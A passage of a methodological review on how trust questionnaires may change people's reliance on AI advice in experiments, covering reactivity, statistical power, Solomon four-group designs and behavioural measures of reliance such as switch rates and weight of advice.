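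Participants also rated their confidence in their own answer on each problem, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. If Srinivasan and Thomason removed only the trust question for the other group, that group still gave 60 confidence ratings during the session. The comparison would then test the effect of adding trust ratings for people who were already rating their confidence regularly. If being asked for a judgement on every problem makes people more cautious, it might already have done so in both groups.

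Both groups presumably also learned the right answer after every problem, and this feedback could outweigh any effect of the trust question. Srinivasan and Thomason note that people in most real settings do not get such immediate feedback, so asking could have more influence there.

### How large an effect the tests could have missed

The last column of the table gives the chance of a statistically significant difference in each main comparison if asking about trust had an effect of 0.38, the laboratory average.

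| Comparison | Times asked | People asked / not asked | Effect (d) with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting d = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrills and colleagues, block of 30 | 1 | 59 / 90 | 0.47 | About 60% |
| Schrills and colleagues, block of 20 | 1 | 126 / 23 | 0.64 | About 40% |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 30 | About 30 / 30 | 0.74 | About 30% |

In Srinivasan and Thomason's comparison, an effect of 0.74 would change the switch rate by roughly 15 percentage points. The average effect across all the behaviours in Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.24. If that were the true effect here, even the block of 30 would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

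A rough average of the results from the block of 30 trust questions and Srinivasan and Thomason's switch rates narrows the range somewhat, giving an effect of −0.08 with an interval from −0.36 to +0.19. On these figures, trust questions are unlikely to increase reliance by as much as the 0.24 average, but they could reduce it by that much. The calculation assumes one trust question has the same effect as 30, which may well be wrong.

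The recall explanation predicts opposite effects on trusting and wary people, which these averages would also miss. Such effects should make behaviour vary more from person to person, and the puzzle experiment offers a weak check. In the block of 30, the standard deviation of agreement was 20.2 points among people who had rated their trust and about 20.0 among those who had not.

The spread is not a sensitive measure, though. Suppose a trust question widened the gap between the trusting and wary halves of a sample from 20 points to 30. An overall standard deviation of 20 points would then rise only to about 23, and with groups of this size it would have to reach about 25 for the difference to be statistically significant.

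### The length and wording of the questionnaire

In the puzzle experiment, some people answered one trust question and others answered twelve, which provides some evidence on whether the longer scale has more influence, as McGrath and colleagues suspected. Schrills and colleagues found no clear difference, but they again included the first block for people who had not yet rated their trust.

The block immediately after the questions is more informative when taken alone. Among people who answered early, agreement in that block was 74.8% after twelve items and 74.4% after one. Among those who answered late, it was 79.9% after twelve items and 84.1% after one. The 4.2-point difference in the late group is in the direction Schrills and colleagues predicted, but its rough interval runs from 12 points lower to 4 points higher after twelve items than after one.

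The wording of the 12-item scale is another reason to think it could affect people. In the order McGrath and colleagues give, the first five statements are all unfavourable. They describe the system as deceptive, underhanded and likely to have a harmful outcome, and the respondent as suspicious or wary of it. A participant who completes the scale before a task has to consider these possible problems with the AI before she reaches "I am confident in the system".

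This might make her more suspicious. Or the accusations may seem so extreme for a puzzle assistant that she firmly rejects them, which would raise her trust score once the researcher reverses those answers. Gutzwiller and colleagues counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. They also found a positive skew in people's answers, but that does not show whether completing the scale changes how much people rely on a system.

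A positive skew that stays the same throughout a session would raise every rating by a similar amount, so it wouldn't create a false rise or fall in trust. But people may answer a long questionnaire less carefully when they see it repeatedly. Suppose a trusting participant first gives 6 out of 7 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one. After reversal, the 2s become 6s, and her average is 6. Later she gets bored and ticks 6 for every statement. Her answers to the five unfavourable statements now become 2s, and her average falls to 4.3. Her trust would appear to have dropped, although only her attention had changed. A single question doesn't have this problem, but people can also answer it without much thought.

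Researchers could test how the wording affects people by giving some only the seven favourable statements and others only the five unfavourable ones. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are distinct enough to measure separately. If thinking about an AI's reliability encourages people to follow it and thinking about deception discourages them, the two effects could cancel out in people who complete the full scale. Researchers would then find no difference between these people and those who answered no questions.

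### Asking during a task or afterwards

Some researchers ask about trust during a task because waiting until the end has its own drawbacks. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, studied how people's trust in a robot changes when it fails, and how this affects whether they control it themselves or let it operate autonomously. They argued that a questionnaire at the end of a run hides changes in trust during the run. It can also give too much weight to the beginning and end, because people remember those parts best.

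These are good reasons to ask more often, but they don't show that frequent questions are harmless. Interruptions may be more disruptive while someone is operating a robot than between puzzles. An operator who stops to think about her trust may lose track of where the robot is going, and may leave it in autonomous mode because she is busy answering. She would then appear to rely on it more, even if her trust was unchanged or had fallen.

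Researchers could separate the effect of the trust question from that of the interruption by comparing drivers who rate their trust, drivers who answer an equally long but unrelated question, and drivers who are asked nothing. If both questioned groups relied on the robot more than the drivers who were asked nothing, the interruption would be a more likely cause than thinking about trust.

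## How a reactive trust question would distort a calibration study

The direct tests were too small to rule out a modest effect of trust questions on reliance. Comparisons between groups can still be valid if such an effect exists, but estimates of how much people trust or rely on an AI would usually be inaccurate.

### Wrong levels and wrong treatment effects

Suppose a company wants to know whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Half of the participants in its experiment see only the AI's answers, and half also see its explanations. If nobody asked about trust, people would follow wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 30% of the time with them. But the researchers ask everyone for a trust rating after every problem, which makes some people more careful. The table shows two possible results.

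| Over-reliance | Without explanations | With explanations | Benefit of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rates trust | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Rating trust has the same effect in both groups | 34% | 24% | 10 points |
| Rating trust affects only the group without explanations | 34% | 30% | 4 points |

If the ratings affect both groups equally, the researchers correctly conclude that explanations reduce over-reliance by ten points. But their figure for each group is six points too low for ordinary use, where nobody asks for ratings. If the company planned to omit explanations as long as over-reliance stayed below 35%, it would release an AI whose users follow 40% of its wrong advice. Many conclusions about trust calibration depend on absolute levels, including any claim that people trust a system too much.

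If the ratings affect only the group without explanations, the estimated treatment effect will be wrong. This could happen if rating their trust prompts people to check the AI's answers, and people with explanations were already checking them. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, describe the same problem in health research. When a walking programme gives people pedometers, a trial of it may also use pedometers to measure how far everyone walks. The control group then gets part of the programme, which makes the programme look less effective than it is.

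The smaller benefit is also much easier to miss. If over-reliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 100 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point benefit but only about a 20% chance of detecting a four-point one. The researchers would probably report no clear benefit from explanations.

Trust questions could also make a treatment look more effective than it is. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley imagined showing people a film against prejudice just after they had completed a 100-item test of antisemitism. Without the test, some viewers might enjoy the love story and miss the film's message, so the film might change attitudes only among people who had taken the test. Similarly, participants who know they will have to rate an AI may read explanations that ordinary users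 would skip. Over-reliance might then fall from 40% to 30% in the experiment, but only from 40% to 38% in ordinary use.

The few experiments that Campbell and Stanley could cite had found either no interaction between the pretest and the treatment or a weaker treatment effect among people who took a test first. They also pointed out that whether such an interaction is a problem depends on where researchers want to apply the result. Schools test pupils all the time, so a teaching method that works only on tested pupils may still be useful. People who use an AI at work don't normally rate their trust in it every minute, so a result that holds only for people who do may not apply to them.

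### Crossing the treatment with the question

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to detect these interactions. In his four-group design, researchers randomly decide who gets the treatment and, separately, who takes a test beforehand. Everyone takes the final test. An equivalent trust study would randomise who sees explanations and who rates their trust, and record over-reliance in all four groups.

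| Over-reliance | Without explanations | With explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not rate trust | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Rated trust | 34% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 37% | 30% | |

The averages in the bottom row give a seven-point benefit of explanations, and those in the last column give a three-point effect of rating trust. The benefit of explanations is 40 − 30 = 10 points for people who did not rate their trust and 34 − 30 = 4 points for people who did, so the interaction is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The seven-point average therefore describes neither group well, and the company should use the ten-point benefit.

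If everyone also rates the AI once at the end, the same experiment can compare the final ratings of people asked often with those of people asked once.

Solomon designs are rare outside laboratories and classrooms. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found only ten eligible studies that measured behaviour, and only weak evidence of interactions. Two of those studies show how much the results can vary.

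In a study of Cherokee women, health educators visited some of the women at home to encourage cervical screening. Among women interviewed beforehand, 71% of those visited later reported being screened, compared with 65% of those not visited. Among women not interviewed beforehand, the figures were 76% and 63%. The visits seemed about twice as effective without the earlier interview, much like the explanations in the invented example. But even with 815 women, a difference of this size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

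A Norwegian study of sex education found a larger interaction in the other direction. Among students who had completed an 80-item questionnaire, condom use was 70% with training and 51% without. Among those who had not, it was 43% with training and 52% without. The interaction is about 28 points, with a rough 95% interval from 7 to 48. It comes from a subgroup of 403 students, only 49 of whom had the training without the questionnaire, and it was no longer statistically significant six months later. The researchers suggested that the questionnaire may have made students think about their own behaviour and so get more from the training, but the study is weak evidence for this.

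### Trust after every success and failure

Studies that track trust over time have no comparison group that isn't asked about trust, but we can still work out which of their findings depend most on the assumption that asking doesn't change it.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory on 40 pairs. For each pair, participants chose the picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

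After the last pair, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups. Reactivity probably wouldn't change this order, because all three groups answered the same question equally often. It could change the size of the gaps, though. If rating trust makes people pay more attention to mistakes, it would affect the group that saw twelve mistakes more than the group that saw four.

Trust scores would be hard to interpret even without reactivity. The group with the 80% reliable aid averaged 74 on the trust slider, but only 54 on the 12-item scale shortly afterwards. A researcher could describe the same people as fairly well calibrated or as far too distrustful, depending on which measure they used.

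Yang and colleagues also found that trust fell by about four or five points after wrong advice and rose by one or two after correct advice. A constant bias in the ratings would not affect these figures, because each is the difference between two ratings by the same person. But having to move a slider straight after a mistake might make people record a reaction that would otherwise have faded. An earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues describe is somewhat reassuring, because trust dropped sharply after failures even though people rated it only five times.

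Another of their findings is more vulnerable to this distortion. When people had first picked the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues interpret this difference as outcome bias, a tendency to judge advice by how things turned out. However, participants rated the aid immediately after reading that their final answer was wrong. If they hadn't had to rate it, someone who felt annoyed might never have held the result against the aid. Asking some people again a few trials later would show whether the extra loss of trust lasts.

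### When the AI gets better or worse

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people identify the dominant colour in images over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated system. The system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in one group and fell from 100% to 50% in another. Trust declined in both. In a second experiment, trust rose in a group whose system improved from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is difficult to recover once people have used an unreliable system.

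Trust questions could have contributed to that difficulty. Someone asked to rate a system while it is no better than a coin flip has to form an opinion of it, and may keep that opinion as the system improves. Someone who isn't asked might form a first opinion later, from better evidence. Initial elevation, the tendency for first ratings to run high, could also exaggerate a decline. But it can't easily explain the rise in the group that started at 70%, so the difference between a very poor start and a moderately good one is the more secure finding. Researchers could test the claim about recovery by including people who give their first rating after trial 300.

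*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), a follow-up using a similar task, found a different pattern. Its 80 participants had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation. They rated their trust 31 times, once after practice and then after every ten trials. Average trust stayed flat in both groups, while the switch rate tended to rise when the system improved and fall when it got worse.

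Even if the trust question changed people's behavior, the opposite trends in switching would probably remain, because both groups rated their trust on the same schedule. Those trends don't necessarily mean that people noticed the system changing. When a system is always right, people disagree with it only when they are wrong, and they may already feel unsure of those answers.

The flat trust ratings are harder to interpret. Participants received no feedback, so they may not have known that the system had changed. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore told another 80 people the right answer after every trial. The group that started with a reliable system reported higher trust throughout, but trust still didn't follow the changes in reliability. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but people may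 also have simply put the slider back where they had left it after several ratings. Repetition doesn't always have this effect, since the ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment changed readily over 40 trials. A group that rated the system only at the end would help to distinguish stable trust from a habit of giving the same answer.

### A slider that people can move at any time

Researchers can let people report changes in trust when they notice them, instead of interrupting them to ask. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) had 65 people direct a robot arm on a simulated space station. The arm moved coloured blocks to a rack using either an algorithm named Gamma, which always placed them correctly, or one named Echo, which put them in the wrong position half the time. A trust slider stayed on the screen throughout,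 and the researchers did not reset it between trials because a reset might have prompted people to give a rating.

Participants moved the slider during 556 of the 2,061 block placements they watched, or 27%. When they moved it, they lowered it by an average of 15 points with Echo and raised it by an average of 16 with Gamma. Reactivity very likely wouldn't change the direction of this difference, since each person used the same slider with both algorithms. The size of the changes is less certain because people chose when to report them. If each algorithm handled about half of the placements and trust stayed the same whenever nobody moved the slider, the average change per placement was only about four points down with Echo and four points up with Gamma.

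Trust may not have stayed the same at those times. A participant who leaves the slider alone may have no change to report, or may be too busy to report one. Most ratings came at the end of a trial, when participants had no more blocks to watch. The slider is also still a trust question, since the instructions told participants to keep adjusting it. One participant moved it to see whether it would affect the robot. The method reduces interruptions, but only a comparison with a group that had no slider could show whether it avoids reactivity.

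### How many people an unasked group needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly 15.7 / d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.24, the average in Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis, that is about 270 people who rate their trust and 270 who don't. For an effect of 0.09, the average in the earlier review of health trials, it is about 1,900 in each group.

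Finding out whether trust questions distort a treatment effect takes many more people than detecting the effect itself. A treatment effect compares two halves of a sample, whereas the distortion is an interaction, which compares the difference between two quarters with the difference between the other two. With the same total number of people, the estimate of the interaction is twice as uncertain. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people, or about 2,200 in total for an effect of 0.24 and more than 15,000 for 0.09. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times as many, as in the title of the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

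In the invented example, the six-point interaction has an effect size of 6 / 25, or 0.24. The company would therefore need about 2,200 people to detect it, compared with about 200 to detect the ten-point benefit of explanations when nobody rates their trust. The statistics blog Data Colada gives a similar example, in which 100 people are enough to study an effect but showing that another factor reduces it by 70% takes 800.

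Few trust studies could afford this. Researchers who only want to know whether explanations work would do better to drop the trust ratings and spend the money on a larger sample.

### Ways to ask less

French and colleagues suggest a cheaper design in which only some participants answer the questions that researchers use to explain an effect. Trust questions often have this role in AI experiments. A study with 400 people could record everyone's reliance but ask a random 100 to rate their trust. The other 300 would give a cleaner estimate of the treatment effect and serve as a comparison group that was not asked about trust. The estimate of trust would be less precise, but this may be acceptable because, if explanations work by changing trust, their effect on trust should be larger than their effect on behaviour.

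Researchers who need to follow trust over time can ask about it at random moments. Each participant might give a rating after six of the 30 problems, without knowing in advance which six. This reduces the number of ratings and lets researchers compare decisions that follow a rating with decisions that don't. But that comparison detects only short-lived effects, because a rating that makes a person more careful for the rest of the session changes both kinds of decision. People who expect a question at any moment may also track the AI's mistakes constantly.

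Asking about trust only at the end keeps the question from influencing earlier decisions. Campbell and Stanley thought that researchers underused designs that test only at the end, because random assignment makes groups comparable without an initial test. Researchers could recover some of the precision that an initial trust rating would have provided by adjusting for something they already know, such as accuracy on practice problems. But a final rating hides how trust changed during the task, as Desai and colleagues objected.

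Another way to track average trust is to ask different people at each time point. One group gives its only rating after problem 5, another after problem 10, and so on. Earlier questions then can't affect the ratings, and any tendency for first answers to run high should affect every group about equally. But researchers can't see how any individual's trust changes, and they need far more participants. To detect a change of 0.24 standard deviations between two time points, a study would need about 540 people rating once each, compared with about 80 people rating twice if their two ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

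### The three-item scale

Researchers who ask repeatedly can at least shorten the questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues built a three-item version of the Jian scale by looking for the items that best matched the rest of the scale and best predicted whether people intended to use an AI. They kept the statements about feeling confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Over 30 problems, a participant would give 90 answers instead of 360 with the full scale.

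Scores on the short scale changed with descriptions of an AI's fairness as well as its performance, although none of the items mentions fairness or integrity. The short scale also drops the statements about deception and harm, which might make some people suspicious. However, this leaves only favourable statements, so researchers who think distrust is a separate attitude would need another measure for it. Repeatedly reading that an assistant is reliable might also influence people. Nobody knows whether three items affect reliance less than twelve, so for now saving time is the better reason to use the short scale.

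### Guidance from health trials

The recommendations by French and colleagues come from MERIT, a British project that combined evidence reviews with an expert workshop. They apply to trials of health treatments, but a typical trust experiment has most of the warning signs they list: a laboratory setting, university students, self-reported answers, repeated measurement and a short time between measurement and outcome.

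Two of the 14 recommendations are especially useful for AI studies. One is to measure every group the same way. If only the people who receive explanations answer questions about trust, nobody can tell whether the explanations or the questions changed their behaviour. The other is to avoid measurements that resemble the treatment. A reminder to consider whether the AI might be wrong does much the same thing as a trust question, so testing the reminder on people who are already rating their trust could make it look useless.

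French and colleagues expect the bias to be small in many trials, and recommend a full Solomon design only when several signs point to a serious problem. But a small bias matters more when the treatment effect is also small, as *In randomization we trust?* (2014) points out about brief advice on drinking. A four-point effect of trust questions would hardly matter when comparing an excellent AI with a terrible one, but it could hide most of the benefit of a slightly better explanation.

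When a study cannot include a large group that isn't asked to rate its trust, French and colleagues suggest including a small one and later combining the results across studies. Ten similar trust experiments, each with 27 people who rate their trust and 27 who don't, would together provide about as much evidence as one experiment with 270 in each group. This would work only if the researchers published all ten results, including those that showed no effect.

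## Behavioural measures of reliance

Researchers can also leave out trust questions and record what people do with an AI's advice. This avoids the problem of what someone means by "7 out of 10", but behaviour depends on many things besides trust. Recording it often requires changing the task, which can change the behaviour too.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers from 2020 to 2025 on whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance. Under-reliance, agreement and switching each appeared in eight. Raees and Papangelis found little consensus on which measures to use, although the choice can determine whether reliance in a session appears heavy or light.

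### Agreement and switching

Agreement is the easiest measure to collect because it needs only a final answer, but it depends heavily on how often people would have chosen the AI's answer anyway. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026), 298 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was correct for 11 of the 15. Final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time. But when participants answered before seeing the advice and their answer differed from the AI's, they switched only 35% of the time. These figures imply that about 60% of first answers already matched the AI's, so most of the agreement did not come from the advice.

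The switch rate leaves out cases where a person's initial answer already matches the AI's, but people then differ in how many chances they have to switch, and on which problems. For example, an expert may disagree with an AI mainly when it is wrong, so she will rarely switch even if she thinks highly of the system.

In the last two of eight tasks, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) had the AI always recommend something other than the participant's first choice, so everyone had the same number of chances to switch. Each task had two options tied for best, so the AI could disagree with everyone and still give good advice. However, people may react differently to an AI that never agrees with them, and participants who had already picked one of the best options gained nothing by switching. These tasks also couldn't measure over-reliance, because the advice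 was always good.

Reliance also depends on people's confidence in themselves. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 study in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two people who both rate an AI 7 out of 10 may therefore behave differently if one rates her own ability 9 and the other rates hers 5.

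Whether people rely on a robot can depend even more on the situation than on the person. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would obey. During a fire alarm, 93% said they would follow a roughly human-shaped robot to the assembly point. If the same robot told them to unplug another robot's internet cable, 66% said they would do it, and only 25% said they would give it their identity card. These figures should have been similar if obedience measured only trust in the robot.

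Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with a robot, and their reasons included its appearance, its voice and the situation. In an earlier experiment, researchers had instead asked people who followed a robot whether following it meant they trusted it. Weerawardhana and colleagues think that question may have made people more likely to say yes.

### How far an estimate moves

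When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units, the AI forecasts 140, and she settles on 110. Her weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.25. Ignoring the AI would give 0, adopting its forecast would give 1, and averaging the two forecasts would give 0.5.

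Weight of advice captures partial reliance, which a switch rate misses, but it is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had forecast 102 and the manager had moved to 101, her weight of advice would have been 0.5, although she had changed her forecast by only one unit. If the AI had also said 100, the formula would have required dividing by zero. Many researchers ignore minus signs in the calculation, so a manager who reacted to the AI's 140 by lowering her forecast to 90 would also score 0.25, despite moving away from the advice.

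A second advisor makes it harder to infer reliance from how much a person revises a forecast. If one AI forecasts 140 and another 80, a manager who keeps her initial forecast of 100 may have ignored both, or she may have given the second AI twice as much weight as the first. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses this problem by showing participants a company's AI and a personal AI separately in some rounds and together in others.

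Weight of advice is rare in this field. Only one of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used it, because almost all the others had people choose between fixed options.

### Scoring reliance against the right answer

None of these measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Most researchers who want to know this use one of two approaches, each of which Raees and Papangelis found in ten papers. The traditional approach uses only the AI's answer and the person's final answer, so anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer counts as having over-relied. The newer approach also uses the person's first answer, and counts only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was initially right.

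The newer approach produces two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

The table applies both approaches to the invented participant from the first section, who worked through 30 two-option problems with an AI that was right on 21.

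| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, out of all wrong advice | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Over-reliance, out of disagreements where the AI was wrong | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| Over-reliance, out of all disagreements | 1 / 12 | 8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 5 / 8 | 63% |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 21 / 30 | 70% |

The over-reliance rate here ranges from 8% to 67%, depending on which cases are counted. Raees and Papangelis give the definition that produces 8% in the appendix to their review, but their description of the traditional approach matches the one that produces 67%. In five of the six cases counted as over-reliance under the second definition, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before she saw the AI's, so the advice didn't cause her mistake, though it may have kept her from noticing it.

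Accuracy is the most common measure in the review but one of the least informative about reliance. This participant got 70% right, the same score she would have got by copying every answer from the AI. The two relative scores distinguish these cases. Someone who copies every answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement scores about 50% on both. In each case the two scores add up to about 100%. The participant's 63% and 75% add up to 138%, so she was telling good advice from bad to some extent.

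Using both scores would also help show how a trust question affects people. If the question only makes them warier, relative self-reliance should rise and relative AI reliance should fall. If it makes them check the advice more carefully, both scores should rise.

These scores still depend on the task, and will be higher if the AI's mistakes are easy to spot. Each score is also based on few cases.

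### Checking, delegating and asking for help

People can also check whether an AI is right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record which web pages 199 people opened while they answered six factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so checking seems to have been mostly a habit rather than a reaction to particular answers.

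Only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Counting only clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed nearly all the checking.

Participants who reported more trust in chatbots checked the answers less. However, they answered the trust questions after the task, so what they found while checking may have affected their trust. Checking is also an incomplete measure of reliance, because participants agreed more often with wrong answers from a chatbot that used a warm, friendly style, although the style did not clearly affect how often they checked.

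The measurement itself may be part of the reason that 41% of participants checked every time. They had to install the extension, could see which pages it had recorded, and had a "Web Search" button beside every question. After each question, they also had to say which answer the chatbot had given and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but someone who blindly trusts chatbots would behave the same way, so the exclusion can make over-reliance look less common than it is.

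Another measure is whether people hand a task to an AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between writing something from scratch and letting one of three AI advisors draft it. They knew they could edit the draft, so someone might delegate to an AI she doesn't trust much, simply because correcting a draft is quicker than writing one.

Before making these choices, participants had read the three advisors' replies to eight dilemmas and had said each time which advisor they would want to ask about a decision like that. Someone who had named the same advisor eight times might have picked it again to be consistent.

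*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measures whether people seek advice. In ten rounds, participants could get a recommendation from the personal AI only by entering a code before time ran out. This separates people who didn't want the advice from people who tried to get it and failed. But typing a code takes effort, so some people may have skipped advice they would have followed if it had appeared automatically.

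In open-ended work, it can be hard to say what counts as reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) gives the example of a participant programming a break timer. The participant repeatedly asked an AI assistant for design advice, then reviewed the suggestions, edited the instructions and left one proposed rewrite unused. Counting requests would suggest much heavier reliance than counting accepted changes. Scoring against a single right answer doesn't solve this, because a timer can have many good designs.

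### A first answer can change the final one

Switch rates, weight of advice and the two relative scores all require people to answer before they see the advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls this a two-step workflow. In a one-step workflow, the AI's suggestion appears together with the problem. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps, but many AI tools give their answer before the user has formed one.

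Giving a first answer could raise or lower reliance. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it, which would reduce reliance. But working through a problem alone may show them how unsure they are and make them more willing to accept help.

Spillner and colleagues tested this with their graduation task by randomly assigning 152 people to a one-step workflow and 146 to a two-step workflow. Nobody learned whether their answers were right until the end. Giving a first answer increased the odds of agreeing with wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6 (p = 0.001), so the study found no evidence that it reduces over-reliance. If people with the one-step workflow had agreed with half of the wrong advice, people with the two-step workflow would have agreed with about 61% of it. Overall agreement may also have been slightly higher with the two-step workflow (p = 0.06).

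Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's answer. The trust questionnaire came after all 15 cases, so it can't explain the difference. However, everyone saw the same four wrong recommendations, so the result might not hold for other mistakes. Participants also had little at stake, since the scenario was imaginary and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

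Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. According to Spillner and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people performed better with a two-step workflow than with a one-step workflow that included an explanation. In a similar comparison in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance and lower reported trust with two steps. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first.

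Some of this conflict may come from what researchers compared. In the first two experiments, the one-step groups saw explanations, which can increase over-reliance, so the two-step groups may have done better partly because they saw none. This can't account for the increase that Spillner and colleagues found, since they tested both workflows with and without explanations. Whether a first answer helps probably depends on the task and how good people are at it, but all these results suggest that asking for one can change what people do.

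Spillner and colleagues also found that the workflow affected reported trust, in a way that depended on whether the AI gave explanations.

| Reported trust (1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations | Apparent effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 | −0.16 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 | +0.14 |

Neither effect in the last column is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is statistically significant (p < 0.01). This is a real example of the interaction that the invented study of explanations illustrated earlier. A researcher might conclude that explanations raise trust if they asked for first answers to measure switching, but that explanations lower trust if they didn't.

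Many studies ask for more than the two answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence. After reading the AI's advice, they identified which features it had highlighted, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Calculating a switch rate requires only the two predictions. The confidence ratings could make people more cautious, as they seemed to in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The question about highlighted features makes people read explanations they might otherwise skip.

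Researchers can't directly test how giving a first answer affects the switch rate, because people who don't give one have no switch rate. They can still estimate how much advice influences people by having one group answer alone and another answer only after seeing the advice. Suppose 60% of answers match the AI's in the first group and 73% in the second. Without advice, about 40% of the second group's answers would have differed from the AI's. The advice reduced that to 27%, so it changed about a third of them. This estimate assumes that advice never leads people to reject the AI's answer when they would have given the same answer alone. It is also a group average, so researchers can't use it to identify who relies on the AI most.

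### Trust games and changes in trust

Economists often measure trust with money. In the investment game described earlier, people risk the points they send to an AI, so the game may reveal more than a rating, which involves no such risk. But how much people send also depends on how they feel about risk. A participant who expects to get back half of the tripled sum expects 1.5 points for every point she sends. She would earn the most on average by sending all 100, but she might send only 50 because she dislikes the chance of losing everything.

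*Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared trust games with single questions and longer questionnaires. The 228 participants used a simulated AI to make stock-market investments. Only the longer questionnaires detected changes in trust over time, although the trust game did track changes in reliance.

The most intrusive method was also the most sensitive, which is a problem for researchers who hope to avoid reactivity by asking less or not at all. One likely reason is that a questionnaire averages several answers, which cancels out some of the noise in each. But a longer questionnaire might make people think harder about the AI, and so create some of the change it records. The comparison described earlier, between people asked once and people asked repeatedly, could test this.

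The result for the single question may not apply to other tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ratings on a single trust slider did change as the automated aid succeeded and failed.

### Whether behaviour can stand in for trust

Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust and both agreement and switching, so differences in trust ratings account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. They concluded that researchers should treat trust and reliance as separate things, which suggests that measuring reliance can't replace asking people about their trust.

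The true correlation between trust and switching is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one. Each person with the two-step workflow disagreed with the AI on only about six cases, so chance alone would produce roughly half of the variation in switch rates between people. Correcting for this would raise the correlation to about 0.37, which is still far too low for either measure to replace the other.

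Trust ratings predict behaviour better when researchers collect them just before a decision and average them over many people. Srinivasan and Thomason used this approach and found strong correlations between trust and switching. Doctors in their study rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Ratings therefore help predict what people will do next, at least among people who have just given one.

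Working backwards from an interaction to a person's trust is harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, four of which were simple rules. One rule used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. Another kept a running score, which started at 0 and changed after each problem according to this formula:

new score = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

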